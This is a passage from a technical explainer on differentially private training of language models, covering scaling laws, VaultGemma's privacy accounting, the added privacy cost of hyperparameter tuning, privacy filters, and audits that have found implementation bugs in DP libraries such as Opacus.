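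Ramesh and colleagues also found that private fine-tuning can fail to make a model more accurate. They asked each model to write an article on a given topic and used a second language model to check the claims against the real article. On articles about recent AI products, 32.9% of GPT-J's claims were supported before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the figure to 37.7%, but after private fine-tuning at ε = 8 it was 31.6%. They checked whether the private models were relying only on what they had learned in pretraining, and found that they were not.

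### Scaling laws for private training

Training a language model privately from the start takes too much computation to tune the settings by trial and error. McKenna and colleagues fitted a function that predicts the model's loss from three numbers: its size, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio σ/B. They trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in masked words, at 18 noise levels and without noise, always with a real batch of 1,024. Since σ/B largely determines how well a model learns, a run with little noise at this batch size can stand in for one with a much larger batch and a normal σ. To plan a run, they list every combination of model size, batch size and steps that uses the same amount of computation, compute σ/B for each with a privacy accountant, and choose the one with the lowest predicted loss.

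For the same amount of compute, the best private models are much smaller than ordinary ones and train on far more tokens per parameter. With 10²² operations and 100 million people's data, the best private model has around 10⁸ parameters, against about 10¹⁰ without privacy. Ordinary models are usually trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, but 1,000 to 100,000 works well for ε between 1 and 10. Even at ε = 1,000, which guarantees practically nothing, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaves more like it does at ε = 1 than like it does without noise.

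Extra computation also eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found little benefit beyond 10²⁰ operations, where the best model had 114 million parameters. The table of batch sizes above shows the same limit, since past 10,000 examples per batch only more data or a larger ε would reduce the noise. Raising computation together with either data or ε gives steady gains.

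In a comparison with 10 million people's data, a well-planned run matched the best of three plausible fixed configurations with a fifth of the computation. It used less than a hundredth of the computation needed by the configuration that ordinary scaling laws would recommend. McKenna and colleagues didn't train models with most of the batch sizes they recommend, and they expected the method to understate the benefit of very large batches.

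### VaultGemma

Google used an improved version of these laws to plan VaultGemma. For each model size and noise level, the team tried seven learning rates and fitted a parabola to the final losses to find the best one. It also tried five training lengths and fitted a curve of the form E + A/T^α to extend the predictions to longer runs. The predicted loss for the final run was within 1% of the actual loss.

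That run took 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and σ = 0.614, giving ε ≤ 2.0 per 1,024-token sequence. It processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four passes through the 13-trillion-token dataset. This is about 53,000 tokens per parameter, well inside the range McKenna and colleagues recommend. The noise-batch ratio is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, so with a billion coordinates the noise vector is about 0.04C long.

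A still larger batch would have reduced the noise further. The rule N√(ε/T) puts the turning point near 57 million sequences, about 110 times the batch Google used, so computation limited the batch size. The team had already shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to allow larger batches, which also means that each unit of the guarantee covers less text. Even with the shorter sequences, each update required 2,048 chips, each processing 64 groups of four sequences.

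#### Why the central limit formula fails here

For VaultGemma's settings, the central limit formula gives an ε of about 0.25 (μ ≈ 0.05 at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰), while the numerical accountant gave 2.0. Rare single steps account for most of the difference.

A single step can produce a privacy loss of 1.7. The formula puts a loss that large about 36 standard deviations out, because it treats the run's total loss as normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 0.05. When a sequence is in the batch, the attacker's score from the membership test has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.614. If the noise pushes the score above about 4.9, the loss from that step exceeds 1.7. The chance of this happening across the four or so batches that contain the sequence is about 5.5 in 10 billion, which is five times δ. Applying the earlier formula for δ(ε) to single steps alone gives ε ≈ 1.7.

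The rest of the gap may come from N, the number of sequences in the dataset. The figure used here, 12.7 billion, is inferred from the token count. If the dataset held about 9.5 billion sequences, the single-step estimate would reach 2.0. In either case, a developer who relied on the central limit formula would have reported a privacy budget several times too small.

#### What the privacy cost in quality

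The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. *VaultGemma* reports the figures in the first four rows, which are percentages of correct answers. The last three rows are the shares of claims that Ramesh and colleagues' checker found to be supported.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
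| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Articles on recent AI products | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Articles on recent science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Randomly chosen older articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 17.6 |

Google describes the result as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. That is fair on average, but VaultGemma trails GPT-2 by nearly nine points on HellaSwag. More surprisingly, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 on the science articles, although its training data probably included them and GPT-2 finished training before they existed. Gemma 3 isn't a clean comparison because it also has a newer design. Gemma 2 2B, which has the same data mixture as VaultGemma but more parameters,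 scored 50.3 on the science articles. The automatic checker agreed only moderately with human judges, so small differences in the last three rows mean little.

Ramesh and colleagues also tested how often a fact must appear before a model learns it in private training. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 epochs, and at ε ≤ 13 the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times per epoch. This result probably exaggerates the problem for large runs. Five facts at each of six frequencies make only about 580 statements per epoch, so unless the training set had other text, the run's noise-batch ratio was at least a thousand times VaultGemma's.

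VaultGemma did better on memorisation. Google tested it for exact copies and for near copies, with up to 10% of the text changed, and found neither. Ordinary Gemma models have memorised less with each generation, but VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 recipe, so a newer recipe can't explain the result. Weak learning may explain part of it, since a model that learns few facts has less to repeat.

The guarantee covers only the pretraining sequences. It doesn't cover the tokenizer, the table that splits text into tokens, which Google built without differential privacy for earlier models. It also doesn't cover data added later, so anyone who fine-tunes VaultGemma on private text needs a new DP-SGD run with its own budget. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* includes VaultGemma among its four test models to find out whether private pretraining changes how a model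 handles sensitive text first introduced in fine-tuning.

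## Does tuning spend privacy too?

Tuning adds to the privacy loss whenever the search uses the private data. If a developer trains twenty private models and keeps the best, all twenty runs use the data, and the choice of the best model also depends on the records. The ε that an accountant computes for the chosen run doesn't cover the other nineteen runs or the selection. Careful accounting often gives the whole search an ε two to four times that of a single run, though attacks on realistic searches have found much less leakage than that.

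### How a winning setting can leak

Publishing a tuned setting can reveal information about the training data, even if the final model is trained with DP-SGD. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier, on 40 synthetic points and tuned the penalty for misclassified points without adding noise. On the original data, raising the penalty reduced accuracy. After they added eight outliers to one class, accuracy peaked at a penalty of about 8. Anyone who sees the published penalty can therefore guess whether the outliers were in the data. The example is contrived, and it shows a leak about eight records together, not one.

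Making every run private helps, but the search can still lose far more privacy than one run. Liu and Talwar (2018) showed in *Private Selection from Private Candidates* that keeping the best of K runs, each with budget ε, can use the full budget of Kε. In a simple construction from Papernot and Steinke, a run ends either well or badly, and it ends badly 73% of the time if a certain record is present and 27% if it is absent. The ratio is e, so one run has ε = 1. The developer runs it ten times and keeps the best result, which is bad only if all ten runs were bad. That happens 4.4% of the time with the record and about twice in a million without it. The ratio is now e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the search has ε = 10 although the developer released only one result.

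### Drawing the number of runs at random

The construction depends on the attacker knowing that there were exactly ten runs. If the search might have stopped after one, a bad result is much weaker evidence. Liu and Talwar's remedy works as follows:

1. Fix the candidate settings and a stopping probability s in advance. Every candidate must meet the same per-run budget.
2. Pick a candidate at random, train it privately and score it.
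3. Stop with probability s. Otherwise, go back to step 2.
4. Release the best model with its settings, and nothing about the other runs.

If each run is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, the whole search is 3ε-differentially private, however many runs it makes on average. In the example above, s = 0.1 gives ten runs on average. A bad final result then has a probability of 21% with the record and 3.5% without it, so the privacy loss is 1.8 instead of 10.

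The proof is short. Let p be the probability that one run produces the released result, p₀ the probability that a run scores strictly higher, and p₁ the probability that it scores at least as high. Summing over all possible numbers of runs gives

Pr[release] = s·p / ((s + (1 − s)·p₀)(s + (1 − s)·p₁)).

Adding or removing a record changes each of the three probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε, so it changes the result by a factor of at most e^(3ε).

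A developer who can name a good enough score in advance can reduce the privacy loss to about 2ε by stopping at the first run that reaches it. If at least one of N candidates reaches the score in half of its runs, the search needs at most 2N runs on average. Liu and Talwar also prove that no general method can avoid the factor of two.

These guarantees hold only if the developer follows the procedure. Someone who draws a single run, dislikes the result and starts again has carried out a different search, with greater privacy loss. Publishing the scores of the losing runs also breaks the guarantee, because the proof applies only if outsiders see just the winner.

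#### The bound for DP-SGD

DP-SGD has a positive δ, so Papernot and Steinke prove a version for Rényi differential privacy. Write RDP(α) for one run's bound at order α and m for the average number of runs. The search then satisfies

RDP(α) + c·(1 − 1/β)·RDP(β) + c·ln(1/s)/β + ln(m)/(α − 1),

where β is any second order the developer likes. The constant c depends on how the developer draws the number of runs. For the geometric distribution, which is the coin-flipping procedure above, c = 2 and m = 1/s. For the logarithmic distribution, c = 1 and the probability of k runs is (1 − s)^k / (k·ln(1/s)). With δ = 0, the formula reduces to 3ε and 2ε.

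Ponomareva and colleagues extend their earlier example (a million examples, batches of 5,000 and σ = 1) to a search over 100 candidates, each trained for one pass. At order 10.29, one run has an RDP of 0.084, which converts to ε = 1.2 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Drawing the number of runs from a logarithmic distribution with a mean of 100 requires s = 0.00154. With both orders set to 10.29, the four terms are 0.084, 0.076, 0.629 and 0.496, and their sum converts to ε = 2.42 for the whole search.

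The table compares this with other ways of accounting for the search. The last column, calculated from the distributions, gives the chance that a particular candidate, such as the best one, never runs.

| Search | ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ | Chance that a given candidate never runs |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 candidates, RDP composition | 4.95 | 0 |
| All 100 candidates, numerical composition | 4.62 | 0 |
| 100 random picks, noisy choice of winner | 3.24 | 37% |
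| Geometric, 1,000 runs on average | 3.45 | 9% |
| Geometric, 100 runs on average | 2.76 | 50% |
| Poisson, 100 runs on average | 2.63 | 37% |
| Logarithmic, 100 runs on average | 2.42 | 69% |

Adding up 100 single-run budgets would give ε = 120. Composition over the combined steps gives a much smaller ε, and it lets the developer try every candidate and publish every score. The noisy choice in the third row is a 2016 method by Abadi and colleagues. It can return a model up to one percentage point less accurate than the best, and occasionally the gap is larger.

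The logarithmic search has the smallest ε partly because it often makes few runs. It stops after one run 15% of the time and makes fewer than 50 runs 60% of the time. Ponomareva and colleagues prefer a Poisson number of runs here because it stays close to its average. Its bound is RDP(α) + m·δ′ + ln(m)/(α − 1), where δ′ is one run's δ at ε = ln(α/(α − 1)). The 2.63 in the table requires a numerical accountant for δ′, and RDP alone gives 4.18. Papernot and Steinke also found a Poisson number of runs best when they tuned a digit classifier's learning rate in 500 repeated searches.

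They summarise tuning as doubling or tripling the privacy budget. That is only a rough guide, since one run uses ε = 0.59 under numerical accounting and every search in the table uses at least four times as much.

The bounds for a random number of runs also require the developer to pick candidates without looking at earlier results. They therefore don't cover Bayesian optimisation, a common method that uses each result to choose the next candidate, though ordinary composition still does. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* describes an alternative called DP-HyPO, which adjusts the probability of picking each candidate between runs and keeps a formal privacy guarantee.

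#### Searching over ε itself

Until recently, every candidate had to have the same budget, so a developer could not use these methods to find the smallest ε that gives an acceptable model. The standard workaround was to start with a small budget and double it until the model was good enough, which can use four times the best budget. The method in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) allows candidates with different budgets. If the selected model came from a run with budget ε, the privacy loss for the whole search is about 2ε, even if the search also tried larger budgets. With candidates at ε = 1, 2 and 4, the total is about 2 if the first is selected and about 8 if the last is.

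This is an ex-post guarantee, meaning that ε depends on the output. Someone deciding beforehand whether to contribute data can count only on the worst case, ε = 8. A developer who lets accuracy set the budget can still use the method to report a defensible ε, and its Rényi version covers DP-SGD.

### How much real searches leak

In *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked the whole search instead of a single run. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 examples, varied the clipping norm, learning rate and number of steps, and drew the number of runs in each search from a logarithmic distribution with a mean of 21. The attacker saw every noisy gradient of the winning run and tried to detect a planted record with an especially conspicuous gradient. Each experiment took 2,000 searches, and the project used more than 4,000 GPU hours.

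| ε of one run | Found by attack, ordinary data and scoring | Found by attack, no other data and rigged scoring | Xiang and colleagues' upper bound | Papernot and Steinke's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5–0.9 | 1.2 | 1.55 | 1.86 |
| 2 | 1.0–1.4 | 2.1–2.4 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1.9–2.1 | 4.3–4.7 | 5.7 | 6.8 |

On ordinary data, the attack never found more leakage than one run's privacy budget allows. Xiang and colleagues take this as evidence that tuning adds little leakage in practice. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because an attack on one ordinary run also often finds much less leakage than its ε allows. The table compares an attack on the search with a proven limit for one run, so the gap between them doesn't show how much leakage the search added.

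With no other training data to confuse the attacker, the attack measured an ε of 4.7, above the 4 that one run allows. Xiang and colleagues conclude that reporting only the single run's ε is not rigorous. A privacy budget must hold for every dataset and every attacker, and this attack exceeded it. The winning model's score gave the attacker almost no extra help, because the score comes from a private model and is therefore private too.

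Xiang and colleagues also tightened the upper bound by using the run's whole trade-off curve. Their bound is one run's ε at a stricter δ (the target divided by m), plus a term for the worst effect of selection. For a run with μ = 1 and a geometric search averaging 100 runs, the selection term is 3.3, compared with 16.5 if the calculation used only the run's (ε, δ) pair. The total ε is about 8.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 4.4 for one run.

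The proven bounds on privacy loss are still high for large searches. At ε = 4 and an average of 1,000 runs, the new bound is 8.95, down from 10.83, while an idealised attack demonstrated a loss of only 4.51. The true loss is between 4.51 and 8.95. Some ways of scoring models leak more than others, and nobody knows which leaks most, so a stronger attack may exist.

### Cheaper ways to choose settings

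Ponomareva and colleagues recommend tuning on public data that resemble the private data, and using the private data only for the final run. Tuning this way uses none of the privacy budget. If no suitable data exist, a developer can use standard defaults, which is common for language models because each run is expensive. A developer can also tune on synthetic data from a differentially private generator. This is post-processing, so it uses no privacy budget beyond what was spent on the generator. Methods with fewer settings, such as automatic clipping, need less tuning.

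A hyperparameter search that has to use private data can use less of it. *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* (Koskela and Kulkarni, 2023) proposes tuning on a random subset and extrapolating the best settings to the full dataset. Most records never enter the search, and the runs are shorter. In the paper's experiments, this consistently gave a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than Papernot and Steinke's method. Small batches help for a similar reason. With σ and the number of passes fixed, cutting the batch size to a quarter roughly halves ε, so a developer can search with small batches and use large ones only for the final run.

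A developer can also tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) gives scaling rules that depend only on the architectures and privacy parameters, so the transfer itself adds no privacy loss. If the small models were trained on private data, the privacy loss from training them and choosing among them still counts towards the total.

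In federated learning, *DP-HYPE* (2025) has each client test the candidate hyperparameters on its own data and vote, then counts the votes with differential privacy.

### What reported budgets leave out

Most papers report only the final run's ε. Hu and colleagues, who tried 23 configurations for the smaller GPT-2 and 60 for each Llama-2 setting, say openly that they follow earlier work in leaving the search out of ε. Under Xiang and colleagues' bound, ε rises from 4 for one run to 7.4 for a search whose number of runs is drawn from a geometric distribution with mean 100. *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026), on models that adapt to new data after deployment, estimates its own privacy loss from tuning by citing the rule of two to three times that of one run. *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning* (2025)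 proves, for linear classifiers, that a single budget covers both training and tuning.

Papernot and Steinke suggest publishing two privacy figures, one for the final run and one for the whole system. Ponomareva and colleagues agree, but they doubt that the second can ever be complete, because an engineer who has worked with a dataset for years will start from good settings, and no theorem accounts for that experience. They consider it most important to train the released model itself with differential privacy. This is sensible advice for a developer with limited time, but a reader comparing two papers at the same ε can't tell whether one model was tuned over a hundred times as many settings.

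### Decisions made during a run

Choosing among the checkpoints of one run adds no privacy loss for the training records, because the privacy accounting already assumes that the attacker sees every step. If the validation records are private, though, stopping when their score stops improving reveals something about them. Adding noise to the score limits this leak. With 10,000 validation records, one record changes accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, so noise with a standard deviation of one point gives a noise multiplier of σ = 100. A hundred such checks have a total ε of about 0.4 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

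Stopping early also affects which ε a developer can report. If a developer plans 10,000 steps but stops at 6,000 because the model looks good, the ε for 10,000 steps is still valid. The standard theorems don't justify reporting the smaller ε for 6,000 steps, because they assume that nobody chose the stopping point by looking at the results. The same problem arises when a developer extends a run past T or changes σ along the way. A σ schedule fixed in advance needs no special treatment.

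Ryan Rogers and others introduced two tools for such cases in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016). A privacy filter enforces a cap that the developer sets before training. Before each step, it adds that step's privacy loss to the running total and halts the run if the sum would exceed the cap. For Gaussian noise on full batches, each step adds 1/σ² and the cap is μ². With μ = 1, a developer can run 400 steps at σ = 20. If progress stalls after 200 steps, the developer may switch to σ = 10, which quadruples the loss per step, and run 50 more. Google's logged training program for Gboard works the same way, halting when ρ exceeds its limit.

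Filters give privacy bounds as tight, or nearly as tight, as those from planning everything in advance. *DDUO* (2021), which presents a tool that tracks privacy while a program runs, reports that filters have no penalty under basic composition and slightly worse constants under advanced composition. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) later built filters that essentially match advanced composition.

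An odometer has no cap and gives a running upper bound on the privacy spent, which stays valid whenever the developer decides to stop. Rogers and others prove that, in exchange for this flexibility, any odometer must sometimes give a slightly larger figure than a plan fixed in advance. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) explains one way to build an odometer, which is to run several filters with different caps, so that its reading moves in jumps.

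The most accurate accountants are the hardest to use this way. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) proves that combining the full trade-off curves of the steps so far, and halting when the result crosses the cap, can fail to enforce the cap. Suppose the developer can choose between two next steps whose curves cross, so that one leaks more through rare large losses and the other through frequent moderate ones. A developer who chooses based on the previous output can pick whichever step is worse for that output, and the combination can leak more than if either step had been fixed in advance. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) works out which families of steps avoid this problem.

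A developer also can't simply count the privacy loss that the actual outputs showed. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (2026) describes valid filters based on that loss as difficult to construct. If σ or the batch size in DP-SGD changes in response to results, a Rényi filter is safer. It adds up the Rényi privacy loss at one order fixed before training, which gives a somewhat larger ε.

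## How is a training run tested, and which errors have tests found?

An accountant calculates ε for the algorithm on paper, but the program that trained the model may do something else. A privacy audit tests the program by training models with and without a planted record (a canary), attacking them, and turning the attack's success into a lower bound on ε. If that lower bound exceeds the reported ε, the code or the proof is wrong. Audits and code checks have found noise thousands of times too small, as well as subtler faults in widely used libraries. Audits can't show that a run is private, because a better attack may exist.

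### One audit and its counts

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited a training method called Backpropagation Clipping, which Timothy Stevens and others had just published with its code. The method reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits with a claimed ε of 0.21 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The audit used only the finished models:

1. Choose a canary. The team tried 25 test images, each with a wrong label, and kept the one that its attack detected best. A checkerboard pattern in the corner made the image more conspicuous.
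2. Choose an attack. This one answers "present" if the model's loss on the canary is below 2.64, a threshold picked with 2,000 extra models.
3. Discard every model from the first two steps, so that the final counts are a fair test.
4. Train 100,000 models on the 60,000 original images, and 100,000 on the same images plus the canary.
5. Count the answers. The attack said "present" for 174 models trained without the canary and for 4,922 trained with it.
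6. Put confidence limits on both rates. The Clopper–Pearson method, which gives exact limits for a proportion, put the false positive rate below 0.274% and the true positive rate above 4.491%.
7. Convert the limits into ε. Rearranging TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ gives ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR), which is 2.79 here.

The probability that this result arose by chance in sampling is below one in ten billion. If ε were 0.21, an attack with 174 false positives could have had at most about 216 true positives.

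Without step 6, the raw counts would give ε = 3.34, and the error would be much larger with small samples. For example, if an attack happens to detect one canary and raises no false alarms, its measured FPR is zero and the formula gives an infinite ε.

The number of models also limits the ε that an audit can prove. Even if an attack makes no errors on 1,000 models of each kind, the audit can prove an ε of at most 5.6 at the usual 95% confidence, because the true FPR might still be as high as 0.37%. Proving ε = 8 with such an attack would take about 11,000 models of each kind.

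### Auditing with a single run

Training thousands of copies of a large language model is impractical, so Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, plant many canaries in a single run. A coin toss decides whether each canary enters the training data. After training, the auditor guesses the tosses and may abstain when unsure. With δ = 0, differential privacy limits the chance of guessing any toss correctly to e^ε/(e^ε + 1). If the auditor guesses 100 tosses and gets 90 right, the lower 95% confidence limit on the success rate is about 84%, so ε is at least 1.6 at that confidence level.

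Auditing with one run gives weaker evidence than auditing with many. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that for some algorithms the one-run method's lower bound seems to stay below the true ε however much data the auditor has. An extreme example is a procedure that publishes only whether the number of canaries in its data is odd or even. Removing any canary changes the answer, so no finite ε holds. An audit with many runs keeps all the other records fixed and detects the canary every time. A one-run auditor trying to guess the 1,000 coin tosses that decided which canaries were included learns only whether the total is odd or even, and so guesses each toss no better than chance.

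### How close audits come to the proved ε

A test's result depends on what the attacker sees and controls. Milad Nasr and others compared attackers of increasing power in 2021, and the strongest reached the proved bound for DP-SGD. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues point out that results this close to the bound had required both implausible conditions, such as a dataset designed entirely by the attacker, and thousands or millions of training runs. Their method requires neither, but the auditor must change the training code to insert a chosen gradient as the canary.

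Attackers who see only the finished model can also come close to the proved ε. Modi and colleagues cite audits that certified an ε within about 30% of the proved one, including some in which the canary was a planted image. In other settings the gap is large. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) gives a rough way to predict it by treating the model's loss as linear. Under that assumption, the attacker learns only the total of all the noisy sums. A canary adds C to that total for each batch it was in, or about qTC, while the noise grows to σC√T. The totals with and without the canary are therefore about q√T/σ standard deviations apart.

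With q = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the separation is 0.25 at σ = 4, the same as for an attacker who sees every step. At σ = 0.5, the separation is 2, compared with 7.3 for that attacker, and ε falls from 57 to roughly 10. Hiding the intermediate steps helps most when the noise is low, because the few steps that expose the canary are hidden in the total. The rule predicted audit results well in the paper's experiments, but the paper also constructs cases where it understates the leakage, so it can't replace an accountant.

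Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, want audits that need few runs, test the whole program without modifying it, and come close to the true ε. They find that no audit of DP-SGD yet does all three. A gap between the audited and proved ε doesn't always mean that the attack was weak, because the proved bound may be loose, as it is for shuffled batches.

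### Errors that weaken the guarantee

Most of the known errors let one record change the sum by more than the noise is scaled for, without changing the σ in the accountant. The table assumes a program that reports σ = 1 and uses batches of 1,000.

| Error | Effective σ in the worst case |
|---|---|
| The program divides the sensitivity by the batch size once too often | 0.001 |
| The program clips the batch's average gradient but adds noise as if it had clipped each example | 0.0005 |
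| The program clips the averages of small groups (microbatches) and ignores the doubled sensitivity | 0.5 |
| A layer of the network mixes the examples in a batch | about 0.0005 |

#### Noise of the wrong size

Backpropagation Clipping had the error in the first row. The method clips each layer's input to length 1 and the error signal that flows back into the layer to length 0.01, so one example's gradient for that layer has length at most 0.01. The training loss was an average over a batch of 4,096, so each error signal had already been divided by 4,096 before the program clipped it to 0.01. The program then divided the sensitivity by 4,096 again, so the noise it added was 4,096 times too small.

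For Gaussian noise, the zCDP budget ρ is inversely proportional to the square of the noise scale, so the actual ρ per step could have been as high as 168 instead of the planned 10⁻⁵. The audit's ε of 2.79 was enough to refute the claim, but it gives little indication of how bad the error was. Stevens and others acknowledged the mistake and began increasing the noise, which reduces accuracy considerably. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar bugs.

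They suggest a check that needs no attack. If one example can add a vector of length at most s to the sum, a batch of B examples can't produce a sum longer than B × s. The faulty program failed this test.

#### Clipping an average

Suppose one example in a batch of 1,000 has a gradient so large that it determines the direction of the average. Clipping the average to length C doesn't remove that influence, so taking the example out can reverse the direction and move the clipped average by 2C. With correct per-example clipping, taking it out moves the average by at most C/1,000. Clipping the average is still valid if the noise is scaled to 2C, but then a larger batch no longer reduces the noise in the average.

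Microbatches are a milder case of the same problem. In the earlier example with q = 0.01 and T = 10,000, if σ is reported as 1 but is really 0.5, ε is about 57 instead of 6.

#### Layers that mix examples

DP-SGD assumes that each example's gradient depends on that example alone. Batch normalisation, a common layer in image classifiers, breaks this assumption because it rescales every example using the mean and spread of the whole batch. If three examples have the values 0, 1 and 2 at some point in the network, the layer turns them into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Adding a fourth example with the value 100 changes these outputs to −0.60, −0.58 and −0.55.

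With batch normalisation, removing one example also changes the clipped gradients of the others, as a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Why BatchNorm layer is not compatible with DP-SGD* explains. Another thread, *Opacus' Problem with Batch Norm vs TFP*, puts the sensitivity at the clipping norm C times the batch size, and calls that a very gross overestimate. The strict worst case is about twice as large, since a clipped gradient can reverse direction, changing by up to 2C. Running the examples through the network one at a time avoids the problem, because each image is then normalised using only its own pixels.

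#### Random numbers, rounding and invalid values

Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value, the seed, which developers often save so that others can repeat a run. Anyone who has the seed can regenerate the noise and subtract it, whatever σ is. Ordinary generators aren't built for secrecy, and someone who sees enough of their output can sometimes predict the rest. An audit based only on the model's loss would miss predictable noise, because it still looks random.

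Rounding can also leak information. Suppose a noise generator produces only multiples of 0.01. Adding its noise to a sum of 3 gives outputs such as 3.17, while adding it to a sum of 3.005 gives outputs such as 3.175, so the third decimal place reveals which sum it was. The gaps between the numbers a computer can represent are much smaller, but Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that they are enough to break a standard implementation of Laplace noise.

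Invalid values can get past clipping. Any comparison with NaN ("not a number") returns false, so a rule such as "if the length exceeds C, shrink the gradient" does not shrink a gradient whose length is NaN. One NaN then turns the whole sum into NaN, and adding noise cannot hide it. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, fed invalid values to several libraries, and only Google's differential privacy library handled them correctly every time.

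#### Testing the code instead of the models

An ordinary audit may show that something is wrong without showing where. Cebere and colleagues built a tool that shows at which step of the program a violation occurs, although the developer still has to find the mistake in the code that caused it. The tool needs only two runs of the program:

1. Run the program on a dataset D. Log the input and output of every function that adds noise, and the state of the random number generator.
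2. Run it again on a neighbouring dataset D′ with the same random state, and make each noise function return its logged output.
3. Compare everything outside the noise functions. The private data should influence the program only through those functions, so any difference is a leak.
4. Compare the inputs to each noise function. If they differ by more than the sensitivity that the program declared, the noise is too small.

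The tool found 13 violations in 12 libraries, mostly in software for statistics and synthetic data. IBM's Diffprivlib calculated one noise level in its linear regression from only the lower end of a feature's range, so a feature ranging from 0 to 100 might get no noise in that term. A generator from the company MOSTLY AI ran two private calculations on the same column but counted only one toward the privacy budget, so the true ε was twice the reported value.

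Among the DP-SGD libraries, the tool found one bug in Opacus and none in TensorFlow Privacy or JAX Privacy. A clean result covers only the datasets and program paths that the test tried. The count of 13 is probably too low, because the team stopped at the first bug in each implementation.

### Dividing by a number that depends on the data

The fault in Opacus is in how it divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size. This division is harmless only if the divisor is fixed in advance, but Opacus calculates it from the size of the private dataset, which differs between neighbouring datasets under add-or-remove. Wang and colleagues argued in May 2026 that this makes the true guarantee weaker than the reported one.

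If the program divides by qN, the size of the noise leaks information about whether a record was included. Adding one record changes the divisor to q(N + 1), which multiplies the noise in every coordinate by N/(N + 1). This change is too small to detect in one coordinate but may be detectable across a million. When a model has more parameters than there are training examples, some directions contain only noise and no gradient. Measuring the noise in m such directions separates the cases with and without the record by about √(2m)/N standard deviations per step.

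For a model with 1,485,217 parameters, the size of two of the models that Wang and colleagues studied, trained on the 60,000 images of MNIST, the separation is about 0.028 per step and 0.40 after 200 steps. That corresponds to an ε of about 1.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵, while an accountant would report an ε of roughly 0.02 for σ = 10 and q = 0.005. Raising σ doesn't help, because the attacker is measuring the noise itself. The leak matters for large models trained on small datasets. For a run like VaultGemma's, with about 13 billion sequences and a billion parameters, the separation would be only about 0.001 over all 100,000 steps, even if every coordinate counted.

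The effect also depends on exactly how the program computes the divisor.

| Divisor | When it changes between neighbouring datasets | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| A constant fixed in advance | never | none |
| qN | always, under add-or-remove | grows with model size and steps, shrinks with dataset size |
| qN rounded down | for a fraction q of dataset sizes | none for most sizes, very large for the rest |
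| Number of examples actually drawn | whenever the batch contains the record | mostly hidden, because batch sizes vary by chance |

Wang and colleagues checked the default divisor in Opacus versions 0.9.0 to 1.5.4. Versions 0.12 and 0.13 divide by the actual batch size, and versions 0.14 and 0.15 divide by qN. According to their table, the default in every release from 1.0 on is qN rounded down, although their introduction dates this change to version 1.5. If the user asks for a sum instead of an average, version 1.5.4 doesn't divide at all, and the ordinary guarantee holds.

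Because the divisor is rounded down, the leak depends on the dataset size. With q = 0.005, going from 140,199 records to 140,200 changes the divisor from 700 to 701. For the model above, the two cases are then about 2.3 standard deviations apart after a single step, enough for an attacker to guess correctly between them 88% of the time. Going from 140,200 to 140,201 leaves the divisor at 701, so the divisor leaks nothing. Only one dataset size in 200 is affected, but differential privacy has to hold for every size.

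The audits behind the claim are less realistic than the theory. Wang and colleagues tested four published methods (DPSGD-HF, DPSUR, DP-FETA and PrivImage) for one training step, on datasets of four and five records. All four leaked more than the ordinary guarantee allows. But adding a fifth record to four shrinks the noise by 20%, which is unmistakable across 20,000 or more coordinates. The audits therefore confirm the arithmetic but don't measure how much an ordinary run leaks. Auditing larger datasets took too much computation, so the team calculated theoretical curves for them. At MNIST's full size, the methods that divide by qN had noticeably weaker guarantees than claimed, while DPSUR, which divides by the actual batch size, stayed close to its claim.

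The claim is correct for a program that reads N from private data and reports an add-or-remove guarantee, but it isn't a flaw in DP-SGD itself. Under replace-one or zero-out, N is the same in both datasets, so qN is constant. Lebeda and colleagues say they treat the sample size and the expected batch size as public. Wang and colleagues also accept that the division is post-processing whenever both datasets give the same divisor.

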